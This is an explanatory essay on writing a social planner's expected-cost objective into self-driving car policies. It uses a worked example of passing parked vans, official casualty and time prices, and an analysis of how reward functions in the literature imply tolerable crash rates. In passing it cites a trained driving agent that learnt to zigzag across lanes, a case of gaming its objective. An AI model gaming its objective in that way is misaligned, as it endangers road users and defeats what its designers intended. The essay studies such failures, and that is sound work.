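# Should self-driving cars minimise expected social cost? Writing a social planner's objective into driving policy

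## What does it mean to give a self-driving car a social planner's objective?

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates. The car's driving policy is the rule that turns what its sensors detect into its next movement. Engineers can write that rule by hand or train it on data. It determines how fast the car goes, how much room it leaves, when it gives way and how hard it brakes. Economists who study road accidents judge such choices from the position of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts the costs and benefits to everyone affected, not just to the car's owner, occupants or maker. A car with a planner's objective would follow the driving policy with the lowest expected social cost, which is the sum of the costs to all those people, each multiplied by its probability.

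When a self-driving car passes a row of parked vans on a residential street, a child might step out from a gap that its sensors cannot see into. The car could stop for almost any child who appeared if it were moving at walking pace, but it might not be able to at the speed limit. Its speed therefore determines both how long its passengers take to reach the end of the street and how much danger the child is in. On nearly every such trip no child appears, and driving slowly delays the passengers by a few seconds without preventing any harm.

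Something close to this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school and crossed quickly between it and a stopped Chevrolet Suburban ahead. An empty driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was approaching in the other lane at 17 mph. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but about 40 feet earlier it had been 15 mph.

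Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The second figure comes from Waymo's own model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a wider inquiry to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Obeying the speed limit doesn't settle that question, because a policy that obeys the limit still has to pick a speed below it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report from November 2026, mentions the inquiry but gives no outcome.

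### How a policy trades harm against delay

Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, divide a self-driving car's software into perception, planning and control. On the street with the vans, perception locates the vans and the edge of what the sensors can see. Planning then selects a manoeuvre: hold speed, slow down, move towards the middle of the road, slow down and move over, or stop. Control turns that manoeuvre into steering and braking.

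One way for a car to choose between actions is to score their outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the software tries out many actions, often in a simulator, and learns to select those that earn the highest total from a scoring formula called the reward function. Di and colleagues list its usual components as safety, quick arrival and obedience to traffic rules. The formula adds these together, using explicit weights that set how much harm is traded against how much delay. This makes safety what they call a "soft" constraint, meaning that the car may still do something unsafe if the penalty is smaller than the gain from the other terms.

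Other policies have no such formula. In imitation learning, the software copies recorded human drivers. Nobody enters a figure for seconds or injuries, but the policy reproduces the trade-off between delay and risk that the drivers made when they slowed to pass parked vehicles. (A variant, inverse reinforcement learning, infers an objective that would explain the recorded driving and then optimises it.) Other policies learn from labelled examples. *DriveFoundry* (2026) contains a scene in which pedestrians walk between a parked van and a row of two-wheelers, and the label prescribes a change of speed and a small move to the right, out of the lane. A policy trained on enough labels like this one learns how much delay to accept to protect pedestrians.

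A policy can also set the trade-off by omission. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) describes a simulated car that has to get past a stopped vehicle on a two-lane road. The car drove at different speeds when its software allowed for vehicles that might be just out of view, and crashed into one when it did not. A policy that assigns no probability to what the sensors cannot see gives no weight to the danger of hitting it. The hidden objects in this test were vehicles, but the same reasoning applies to hidden children.

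Any driving policy implies a rate of exchange between time and safety. This follows from a more general point in Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), that a full set of goals determines what an agent will do, and an observer can infer an agent's goals from what it does. Suppose the car passes the vans at 20 mph when it could have gone at 25 or at 15. Compared with 25, it gave up a few seconds and reduced expected harm. Compared with 15, it saved a few seconds and left some expected harm in place. The two comparisons set lower and upper bounds on the rate at which the policy trades time for safety, and observations from other streets narrow the range.

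The bands from different streets may also be inconsistent, with one lying wholly above another. Korinek and Balwit warn that human behaviour can be inconsistent with any single scale of value, and the same could be true of a policy learnt from humans. If the car gives up ten seconds to avoid a certain amount of harm on one street but refuses to give up two seconds to avoid the same amount on another, it could do less harm for the same total delay by driving somewhat faster on the first street and slower on the second.

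Strict rules also involve trade-offs. A hard constraint is a limit that the policy may not cross whatever the benefit, such as a ban on passing parked vans at more than 15 mph. This ban gives unlimited weight to the extra danger above 15 mph and none to the danger that remains below it. Whoever set the limit at 15 mph rather than 10 accepted some extra danger in exchange for faster travel.

### The planner in accident economics

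The planner's way of making this trade-off comes from the economic analysis of accident law. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) defines the social aim as maximising the benefits people get from travel, minus the costs of making it safe and of the accidents that still happen. Safety is at its best level when spending one more dollar on it would no longer prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, so the target is not zero accidents.

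For the car passing the vans, the precaution takes time rather than money, and the planner would slow the car until the next second lost was worth as much as the harm it would prevent. This extends Shavell's argument a little, because his model concerns money spent on safer vehicles and the number of miles people travel, and every accident in it is a crash between two cars. The reasoning at the margin is the same, though, and the traffic regulator in Di and colleagues' scheme likewise aims to minimise the combined losses from precaution and crashes.

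The objective depends on two ideas, and an example of Shavell's shows both. Owners A and B meet on the road 50 times a year, and a crash would cost each of them $25,000. A could spend another $1,000 on a safer car, which would cut the chance of a crash at each meeting from 0.3% to 0.25%. The expected number of crashes then falls by 50 × 0.0005, or 0.025, a year. An expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so across many owners like A there would be about one crash fewer a year for every forty owners.

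A planner would spend the $1,000, because each crash costs A and B $50,000 between them and the saving is therefore 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250. A's own share of the saving is 0.025 × $25,000 = $625, so A keeps the $1,000 if A considers only that share and no liability rule changes the calculation. The other $625 is an externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it.

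In Shavell's example, A bears half of the loss, but the people in a car that hits a child will usually suffer very little of the physical harm. A policy based only on their losses would therefore ignore nearly all of the harm to the child. Conscience and reputation lead occupants to take some of that harm into account, as does legal liability, to a degree that depends on how the law is drawn up. The planner also counts the costs of slower driving to people whom the occupants may forget, such as the drivers held up behind. In Santa Monica the car had no occupants, so any delay from a slower approach would have fallen on Waymo, its next passenger and the traffic behind.

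### Serving the operator and serving everyone

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whether or not it imposes externalities on other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and they acknowledge that these may be separate parties. They usually are for a robotaxi, which has a developer, perhaps a separate fleet company, and a passenger who chooses little besides the destination.

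They illustrate the gap with a recommendation model that succeeds in keeping people on a social network but makes politics more polarised in the process. A car could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a fleet company wants short trips, a smooth ride, unhurt passengers and no traffic fines, and its engineers write software that pursues exactly these goals, without a bug. The car drives past the vans at the speed limit, smoothly and lawfully, and the company gets everything it asked for. The software took the danger to the child into account only to the extent that a collision might jolt the passengers or cost the company money. This car passes the direct test and fails the social one, and better engineering would not help, because the software already does what its operator wants.

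In a failure of direct alignment, by contrast, the car behaves in a way nobody wanted. Di and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained a self-driving car to regulate the speed of traffic on a multi-lane road, and it learnt to zigzag across the lanes.

For Korinek and Balwit, a socially aligned car may still impose risk on people, as long as its balance of good and bad effects is the one society would choose. If the operator cared about every stranger as much as about itself, aligning the car with the operator would also align it with society. They treat altruism as a matter of degree, ranging from slight concern for others to this equal concern.

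The planner's objective asks for more than Korinek and Balwit's workable version of social alignment. Drawing on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about the limits of combining many people's preferences into one ranking, they argue that a society will generally agree on only some comparisons, and they count a system as socially aligned if it respects those. Most people would presumably agree that driving past the vans at 40 mph is worse than at 20, but they may not agree on how 17 compares with 20. A sum of costs ranks those two speeds anyway, but only because somebody has already chosen prices and weights that people disagree about. Simply adding up the costs is also a choice, since Korinek and Balwit mention both the utilitarian option, an equal-weight sum, and a Rawlsian one that considers only how the worst-off person fares.

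### What "risk preference" can mean

When people call a self-driving car cautious or aggressive, they could be referring to any of three settings, which an engineer can change independently.

The price of safety is how much time, money or comfort the policy will give up to avoid a unit of expected harm. Two cars passing the same vans might both count an injury to the child exactly as they count an injury to a passenger, and both ignore how the harm is spread across possible outcomes. One could still go at 20 mph and the other at 15, because the slower car's policy will give up more seconds for the same reduction in harm.

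The weight on others is how much harm to people outside the car counts relative to harm to its occupants. To isolate this weight, suppose the car's speed is fixed and there is oncoming traffic. Moving towards the middle of the road gives the child more room but raises the occupants' risk of a head-on crash. With a weight of one, the car moves out until a further inch would add as much expected harm inside the car as it removed outside. With a lower weight, it stays closer to the vans. Moving out doesn't change the journey time, so the price of safety doesn't affect the car's position.

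Risk attitude concerns the spread of outcomes. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a study of machines that decide on people's behalf, the philosopher Thoma (2022) gives the example of someone who takes a certain £100 over a 50% chance of £300. That person is risk-averse, because they give up £50 on average to avoid the risk of ending with nothing. Suppose the street with the vans has two people on a traffic island instead of the oncoming cars. Close to the vans, the car has some small chance of killing the child; further out, it has half that chance of killing both people on the island. Expected deaths and delay are the same in either position, and everyone in danger is outside the car. A risk-neutral policy ranks the two positions equally, a risk-averse one keeps the car close to the vans, and a risk-seeking one moves it further out.

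Thoma gives a sharper case, in which risk aversion leads to more deaths on average. A self-driving car on a dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills the two people in a car coming up behind. The self-driving car's own passenger is safe either way. Expected deaths are 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay, even after reflection, to rule out killing two, and she finds that neither irrational nor immoral. This is her intuition, not a survey result.

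The standard planner's objective fixes all three settings. It values safety by what the people affected would give up to reduce the danger, gives others a weight of one, and is risk-neutral, since it compares only expected totals. A risk-neutral planner would still slow the car for parked vans because a lower speed reduces the expected harm, so slowing down does not by itself show that a car is risk-averse.

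The car's speed past the vans is also poor evidence of which setting produced it. A car that drives past quickly may have a low price of safety, or a high one that applies mainly to its own passengers. Watching the same car on a sharp, empty bend, where only its occupants can be harmed, would help to distinguish the two settings. If it takes the bend slowly but speeds past the vans, a low weight on the child is the more likely explanation.

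## What would the objective count, and at what prices?

To choose a speed past the parked vans, a planner has to know what each speed does to everyone affected, and what each of those effects is worth. For any driving policy, the expected social cost is

C = Σᵢ ( Σₛ pᵢₛ Vₛ + tᵢ W + uᵢ ) + D + E

The outer sum runs over every person i whom the policy affects: the people in the car, the child, the drivers behind, and the people in any vehicle the car might hit. Each person has a probability pᵢₛ of an injury of severity s (slight, serious or fatal), and Vₛ is the price of that injury. The person also loses tᵢ hours, valued at W dollars an hour, and suffers discomfort or fright valued at uᵢ. Everyone's losses have a weight of one. D is the expected property damage and E is the cost of emissions.

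Governments already make this kind of calculation when they decide on roads and road rules. British officials compare transport schemes by social cost-benefit analysis, under the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2025). Applicants for US federal transport grants follow similar guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2024). The department puts a price on delay partly because safety rules "sometimes include provisions that slow travel" (*Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*). Most of the prices in the formula therefore exist, although officials chose them for judging roads and regulations, not for software that picks a speed several times a second.

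### Predicting who gets hurt

The car has to predict the probabilities. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision, which depends on both the uncertainty about where two road users will be and how badly a collision would hurt them. Both parts depend on whose risk it is. A crash between a car and a bicycle hurts the cyclist far more than the driver, and a driver with the self-driving car in her blind spot can predict its next move less well than it can predict hers. A car that calculates only its own risk leaves out the cyclist's greater injury and the driver's greater uncertainty.

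One study simulated 683 scenes at junctions, merges and on a highway, with a car that minimised its own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two. Each version also took travel efficiency into account. Compared with the car that considered only its own risk, the averaging car reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The car that considered only other people's risk produced the highest total risk because it took on so much itself. This is a reason to count the occupants' risk even when the concern is about people outside the car.

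These results depend on some simplifications. The researchers set by hand how unsure other road users were about the car, and they left out collisions between two other road users. If the car slows for the vans and the driver behind it brakes and gets hit by a third car, his injury belongs in C but would not appear in their total.

### The price of a death

The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* explains that researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, or by inferring it from choices that trade money against danger. They then add up these amounts across enough people for the cuts in risk to total one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average,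 so the value of a statistical life for this group is $14.2 million.

That is also the official US figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, effective from 20 March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and all of the increase comes from adjustments for inflation and real incomes. The department started at $2.5 million in 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008).

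The British price is much lower. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 for a death, £271,003 for a serious injury and £20,892 for a slight one (in 2023 prices, despite the title). Its *Collision Costs* explains that these figures cover medical costs, lost output, and the pain, grief and suffering of the casualty and of relatives and friends. At $1.30 to the pound, the American price of a death is about four and a half times the British one. Differences in income could hardly explain the whole gap, so the methods must matter too, and the British ones are old. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the transport research company TRL, dates the willingness-to-pay method to 1997 and the lost-output method to 1993.

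These figures price small changes in risk, not the death of a known person. The 100,000 people each gave up $142 for a change in risk too small to notice, and few of them would accept $14.2 million in exchange for certain death. Oxera, an economics consultancy, describes the figure as "the value of an individual life, not an individual's life". It suits the van case before any child appears, when the car's speed adds a minute probability of death for whoever might be behind the vans. Once the car detects a girl in the road and has, say, an even chance of killing her, the surveys behind the figure no longer cover the case. This rarely affects what the car should do, because even at $14 million per death, the expected cost of not braking is $7 million, while braking costs a few cents.

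The surveys also measure what people would pay to reduce a risk they already face, whereas the child behind the vans faces an additional risk from somebody else's journey. People generally want more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an old one, so a planner who used the amount they would accept would have cars drive more slowly.

The planner must also decide whether to put a higher price on a child's death than on an adult's. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Health and Wellbeing Approaches* (2026) offers a rule of thumb: count prevented deaths where they are the main outcome, years of life where a measure changes life expectancy, and quality-adjusted years (a year in perfect health counts as one) where it also changes people's daily health. Counting deaths treats all ages alike, whereas counting years gives a nine-year-old several times the weight of an eighty-year-old.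 In 2024 the US consumer product safety agency issued guidance between these two, setting the value for people under 18 at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance with effect from 24 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, a summary on a regulation website.

### Injuries, time and smaller items

Deaths account for less than half of the total harm on the roads. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) counts 1,602 people killed, 27,865 seriously injured and 98,805 slightly injured in 2024. At the British prices, the deaths cost £3.9 billion, the serious injuries £7.6 billion and the slight injuries £2.1 billion, so deaths make up 29% of the total. The true share is probably lower, because people do not report every minor injury to the police.

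Deaths and injuries can also move in opposite directions. In 2025 deaths fell by 4% to 1,538, but the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 4%, according to TRL (2026). At the British prices, the additional serious injuries cost roughly twice what the fall in deaths saved. A fleet operator that judged its driving policy by deaths alone could count such a year as an improvement.

The US Department of Transportation values an hour of travel time at $21.80 on local personal trips and $28.20 on trips between cities, according to Caltrans (2026), California's transport department. Caltrans's own model values a public transport passenger's hour at $16.45. Britain's Department for Transport publishes its time values in the *TAG data book* (2018), last updated in November 2026. Analysts raise these values by 1.5% a year in real terms, according to the department's *Forthcoming change*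 (2026).

The US guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting, because waiting is worse than moving. An engineer could price discomfort the same way, by applying a multiplier to the value of time passengers spend under hard braking. The multiplier would be a guess until somebody measured what passengers would pay for a smoother ride.

Property damage is easier to price. A British collision in which nobody is hurt costs £2,880 on average, nearly all of it damage to property, so a one-in-a-million chance of scraping a van adds about 0.3 pence to the expected cost of each pass. For emissions, the Department for Transport's 2026 update prices a tonne of fine particles from road transport at £111,038 on average, £593,662 in central London and £45,059 in rural areas. At the average price, about a tenth of a gram does a penny's worth of damage. Electric cars still shed particles from their tyres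 and brakes, so a policy that brakes hard slightly increases the cost of emissions.

### The van case in numbers

Suppose the car has one passenger, whose time is worth $20 an hour, and passes the vans for 100 metres at v km/h. The trip past them takes 0.1/v hours and costs 20 × 0.1/v, or 2/v dollars. Suppose too that all the harm falls on people outside the car and consists only of deaths. A death costs $14 million, and its probability at 30 km/h is 1.2 in a billion per pass. If the probability rises with the fourth power of speed, the expected cost of harm is

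14,000,000 × 0.0000000012 × (v/30)⁴ = 0.0168 × (v/30)⁴ dollars.

| Speed (km/h) | Time cost (cents) | Harm cost (cents) | Total (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| 25 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 35 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 17.0 |

The total is lowest at about 30 km/h. It equals a/v + bv⁴, where v is the speed in km/h, a is 2 and b is 0.0168/30⁴. Its slope, −a/v² + 4bv³, is zero when a/v = 4bv⁴, which means the time cost is four times the harm cost. Solving for speed gives v = (a/(4b))^(1/5), or 29.95 km/h.

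The planner stops slowing down at about 30 km/h, even though delay then costs four times as much as harm, because slowing further would add more in delay than it would save in harm. Going from 29 to 30 km/h saves 0.23 cents of time and adds 0.21 cents of harm, so it is worth doing. Going from 30 to 31 saves 0.22 cents and adds 0.24, so it is not. Near the minimum total cost, a 1% increase in speed cuts the time cost by about 1% and raises the harm cost by about 4%, so the two changes balance only if the time cost is four times as large as the harm cost.

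The formula also gives the lowest-cost speed when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Lowest-cost speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Price of a death doubles | 26 |
| Value of time doubles, or the car has two passengers | 34 |
| British price of a death, at $1.30 to the pound | 40 |
| Probability of a death is ten times higher | 19 |
| Probability of a death is ten times lower | 47 |
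| Harm cost includes injuries | 23 |
| Harm rises with the cube of speed | 32 |
| Harm rises with the square of speed | 38 |

Because of the fifth root, doubling a price changes the speed by only about 13% to 15%. The US value was $9.1 million in 2013, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) told analysts to test $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well. Varying a $14 million price in the same proportions would keep the car's speed between 28 and 33.5 km/h. People who disagree sharply about the price of a death could therefore still roughly agree on how fast to pass the vans. Halving the weight on people outside the car would have the same effect here as halving the price of a death.

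The minimum is also shallow. Driving at 25 or 35 km/h costs less than half a cent more per pass than driving at 30. But over a billion passes, driving at 35 instead of 30 would kill one more person on average, so choosing the right speed still matters for a large fleet, even if no passenger would notice the difference.

Leaving out injuries changes the speed more than most disagreements about the price of life do. The row with injuries multiplies the harm by 3.5, the ratio of total casualty costs to the cost of deaths in Britain in 2024, and the speed drops from 30 to 23 km/h. The adjustment is rough because it applies the mix of casualties from all British roads to one residential street. It also assumes that injuries rise as steeply with speed as deaths do, which is unlikely because a slower impact turns some deaths into injuries.

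The fourth power is only an illustrative assumption. Harm should rise steeply with speed, since a faster car travels further before it can stop and hits with more energy, but the exponent cannot be read directly from figures for whole road networks. A witness suggested in evidence published by the UK Parliament that a default 20 mph limit like the one in Wales might reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% to 15%. If every driver slowed from 30 to 20 mph, the fourth power would imply a fall of 80%. Both figures can be right, because a default limit does not affect every road and many drivers slow down by less than the limit drops.

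The assumed probability is open to more doubt. Britain had 409 pedestrian deaths in 340 billion vehicle miles in 2024, or about 0.075 in a billion for every 100 metres driven. The van case assumes 16 times that. A street where children cross between parked vans is surely more dangerous than the national average, which includes motorways, but nobody can tell from these totals whether it is five or fifty times more dangerous. If the probability at 30 km/h were no higher than the national average, the lowest-cost speed would be 52 km/h, above the 30 mph limit on many British residential streets.

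### Terms that are hard to measure

At 1.2 deaths in a billion passes, a fleet would average one death for every 830 million or so times it passed vans like these. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take some 25 deaths, or two billion kilometres of driving on such streets, all at the same speed. Engineers therefore have to work from more common events. In 2024 there were 47 pedestrian casualties of all kinds in Britain for every pedestrian death, so they could estimate the death rate much sooner from injuries. But the share of casualties who die depends on speed, so they would still have to estimate that share separately for each speed.

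A prediction model can estimate a tiny probability without waiting for deaths to occur, but the estimate may depend mostly on the model's assumptions. Tolksdorf and colleagues assume that errors in predicted movements follow a bell curve, on which a probability of about one in a billion corresponds to an error of about six standard deviations. If the true spread of errors were 20% wider than assumed, the probability would be more than 200 times higher, enough to lower the lowest-cost speed from 30 km/h to about 10 km/h.

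Fear has the opposite problem, because it is common and has no official price. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe a self-driving car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in front. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe and still frighten the people in the slower vehicle. The British tables list no harm to a person below a slight injury, so a near miss costs nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that one pass in a hundred at 30 km/h startles somebody who would have paid a dollar to avoid it. Fright would then add a cent to the cost of each pass, compared with 1.7 cents for deaths. If fright also rose with the fourth power of speed, the best speed would be 27 km/h.

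Some fear is a reasonable response to danger that the formula already includes, so a planner who priced that fear as a second risk of death would count the danger twice. The extra social cost is the unpleasantness of being frightened. That cost is real even when the person has overestimated the risk, although a planner might give it less weight if people were likely to get used to the cars.

Slowing down can also delay the cars behind. Suppose three more cars, each with one occupant, are stuck behind the first as it passes the vans. The time cost is now four times higher, and if the following cars posed no danger to anyone, the best speed would rise from 30 to 40 km/h. But they pass the same vans at the same speed. If each of them endangers the child as much as the first car does, the harm is also four times higher and the best speed is still 30 km/h. The best speed is probably somewhere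 in between, since a child is less likely to step into a short gap between two moving cars. A formula that counted the queue's lost time but not the danger from the following cars would therefore make the car drive too fast.

The gap a car leaves in front also matters on a busy road. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many cars fit on a lane by dividing its length by the average space per car, which is the car's length plus the gap ahead. Suppose cars are 5 metres long and keep 25 metres apart. If one cautious car in ten keeps 35 metres instead, the average space grows from 30 metres to 31, and the lane's capacity falls by about 3%. This delays nobody when the road is half empty, but when it is full, a queue forms and keeps growing until demand drops. The same extra ten metres can therefore cause no delay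 or a great deal, depending on traffic that the car may not be able to see.

British appraisal prices this kind of effect using the marginal external cost of congestion, which is the cost of the delay that one more vehicle imposes on everybody else. The Department for Transport had hoped to publish an update in May 2026 but has delayed it. Even an updated figure would only price adding a car to the road, whereas a planner setting a driving policy needs to price the effect of a car already on the road leaving a longer gap or driving more slowly.

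Lazar and colleagues call their calculation a "social planner's optimization problem", and it shows how narrow such a problem can be. It maximises road capacity, mainly by getting self-driving cars to travel close together, and accounts for safety only through minimum gaps between cars. To arrange the traffic, a self-driving car may slow down in front of a human driver until he loses patience and changes lane, but the calculation doesn't count his irritation as a cost.

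The last difficulty is that people may change their behaviour once they know how the car drives. In *Automatorts*, Talley (2019) thinks it plausible that people will try to "outsmart" self-driving cars and take less care, assuming the car will cope. He does not measure this, as his paper is a theoretical model of accident law in which the chance of an accident depends on both sides' precautions.

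In the van case, slowing from 40 to 30 km/h reduces the total cost from 10.3 cents to 8.3. If people then stepped out twice as often in front of the slower car, the harm cost at 30 km/h would double to 3.4 cents and the total would be 10.0. Slowing down would still be worthwhile, but about 85% of the benefit would be lost. Pedestrians' time savings would offset part of that loss, because people who step out more readily spend less time waiting to cross, and a planner values their time at the same rate as the passenger's.

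The other vehicles in Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations did not react to the car, so tests of that kind cannot show whether people respond to how it drives. A company could test this by running cars at different speeds on similar streets and counting how often people step out, although residents might take months to learn how the cars behave.

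## How is such an objective put into driving software, and how has it performed in tests?

The planner's formula assigns an expected cost in dollars to every speed at which the car could pass the parked vans. While driving, a car can calculate the expected cost of several possible manoeuvres and choose the one with the lowest. Engineers can also use these costs before the car drives, as the score a learning algorithm uses to build the policy. A policy that copies human drivers doesn't contain these costs, but engineers can still influence what it learns and restrict what it does.

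### Scoring manoeuvres on the road

Software that scores manoeuvres as it drives first predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. It then generates possible paths and speeds for the car, scores each with a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. The car carries out only the first moment of that plan before the software takes new sensor readings and repeats the process, several times a second.

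Tolksdorf and colleagues, whose simulations compared a car that counts only its own risk with cars that count other people's, use a cost function with four parts:

J = J(path) + J(risk) + J(road) + J(control)

The path term rises with the square of the car's distance from a reference path and with the square of the difference between its speed and a target speed. The risk term is the expected severity of collisions multiplied by a weight. The road term rises near lane markings and road edges, and the control term penalises abrupt changes in speed and direction.

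This resembles the planner's formula but differs in ways that would change how the car drives. The path term is an imperfect proxy for lost time. In the junction and highway scenes, the target speed is 36 km/h. Over 100 metres, a car going 5 km/h below the target loses 1.6 seconds, and one going 10 km/h below it loses 3.8 seconds. The time lost is 2.4 times as great, but the squared penalty is four times as great. The penalty also rises when the car exceeds the target, so whoever chooses the target speed has already made part of the trade-off between time and safety.

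The risk term averages risk over the other road users in the scene, whereas a planner would sum it. If the car endangers a cyclist and nobody else is around, her risk has its full weight against the car's progress. If 19 other vehicles are nearby and in no danger, that weight falls to a twentieth, though her danger is the same. Averaging does not undermine Tolksdorf and colleagues' comparison, because every version of the car meets the same number of road users in a given scene. But a real car using this average would slow down less for a cyclist on a busy road than on an empty one.

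To implement the planner's objective, an engineer would replace the weights with prices. The path term would become seconds of delay, priced at the value of time. The risk term needs more work because Tolksdorf and colleagues measure severity by collision energy. The engineer would have to convert that energy into probabilities of slight, serious and fatal injury, separately for cyclists and people in cars, before applying the official prices.

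### Rewards and the crash rates they accept

In reinforcement learning, the reward function sets the trade-off during training. If the price of a death or the value of time later changes, engineers normally have to retrain the policy, although some methods learn a set of policies that engineers can reweight afterwards.

Rare harms are difficult for the algorithm to learn from. In the van case, a car passing at 30 km/h kills someone once in about 830 million passes. If the reward included a $14 million penalty only when a simulated child died, the algorithm could run hundreds of millions of passes without incurring it, and until then the fastest speed would receive the highest reward. The reward therefore has to penalise predicted risk on every pass, or the simulator has to produce dangerous scenes far more often than they occur on real streets and correct for the difference in frequency.

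Knox, Allievi and colleagues, at Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, worked out how to find the crash rate that a reward function accepts. Their paper, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), compares three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the last it stays parked. Almost anyone would rank them success, parked, crash. If G is the total reward for a drive, there is some probability of success, p, at which setting off scores exactly as well as staying parked:

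G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. The trip that ends in a crash covers half the distance, so the distance driven per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip. A car scores better by driving than by never moving only if it crashes less often than once in that distance.

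A reward published in 2018 for crossing junctions with a blocked view, which Knox and colleagues list in an appendix, shows how the calculation works. The car earns 1 point for getting across, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 every fifth of a second. If we ignore the time charge and score a parked car at zero, crossing and staying parked score the same when p, the chance of crossing safely, is 10/11. That means one crash for every ten successful crossings, or one every 315 metres if a crossing is 30 metres long. With the time charge included, crossing could score better than waiting at an even higher crash rate, because a car that waits for the full minute allowed loses 3 points.

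Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and could do this calculation for nine of the ten they studied most closely. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked, so driving scored higher at any crash rate. The stricter of the other two, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, would still score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The drunk teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, but it could not plausibly be wrong by a factor of 2,000. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, so it should not be judged on road safety.

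The same rewards also imply a dollar value for avoiding a collision. According to Knox and colleagues' appendix, LeTS-Drive loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points in a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 30 km/h, the collision penalty is about 70,000 points, the same as for about 19 hours of driving. At the $20 an hour used in the van case, this values a collision at about $390. The official British value for even a slight injury is about 70 times higher. The penalty is also the same whether the car hits a pedestrian or a wall.

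Another reward, from 2019, subtracts 10 points for a collision and adds 4.9 points for every tenth of a second of driving at 18 km/h, so a fifth of a second of driving nearly offsets a crash. A policy trained on this reward won't necessarily crash constantly, because a collision also ends the run and forfeits everything the car could have earned afterwards. The indifference test therefore measures the trade-off in the reward, and the trained policy may drive more safely than that trade-off implies. But its safety then depends on circumstances in training, such as how much of the run remains, that are unrelated to how badly anyone gets hurt.

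The practical argument for mild penalties is that a large collision penalty can prevent learning. An algorithm that starts with a clumsy policy may learn not to set off at all, which is the correct choice given how badly it drives, and then never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start from a better policy, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods keep the final objective separate from the temporary help the algorithm needs. A planner would want that separation because the value of the child's life doesn't depend on how far training has progressed.

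The paper contains seven other checks. One looks for reward shaping, which means rewarding the car for how it drives instead of for the results. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Both habits usually help, but in the van case either incentive would discourage the car from moving away from the gap where a child might appear. The planner's formula has no term for lane position, which matters only through its effects on people's safety, time and comfort.

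A reward can also omit something that matters, or count it twice. If it depends on progress but not on passengers' comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently. If it includes penalties for both collisions and repairs, it counts damage to the car twice. Progress is also hard to define. A reward proportional to the distance covered gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

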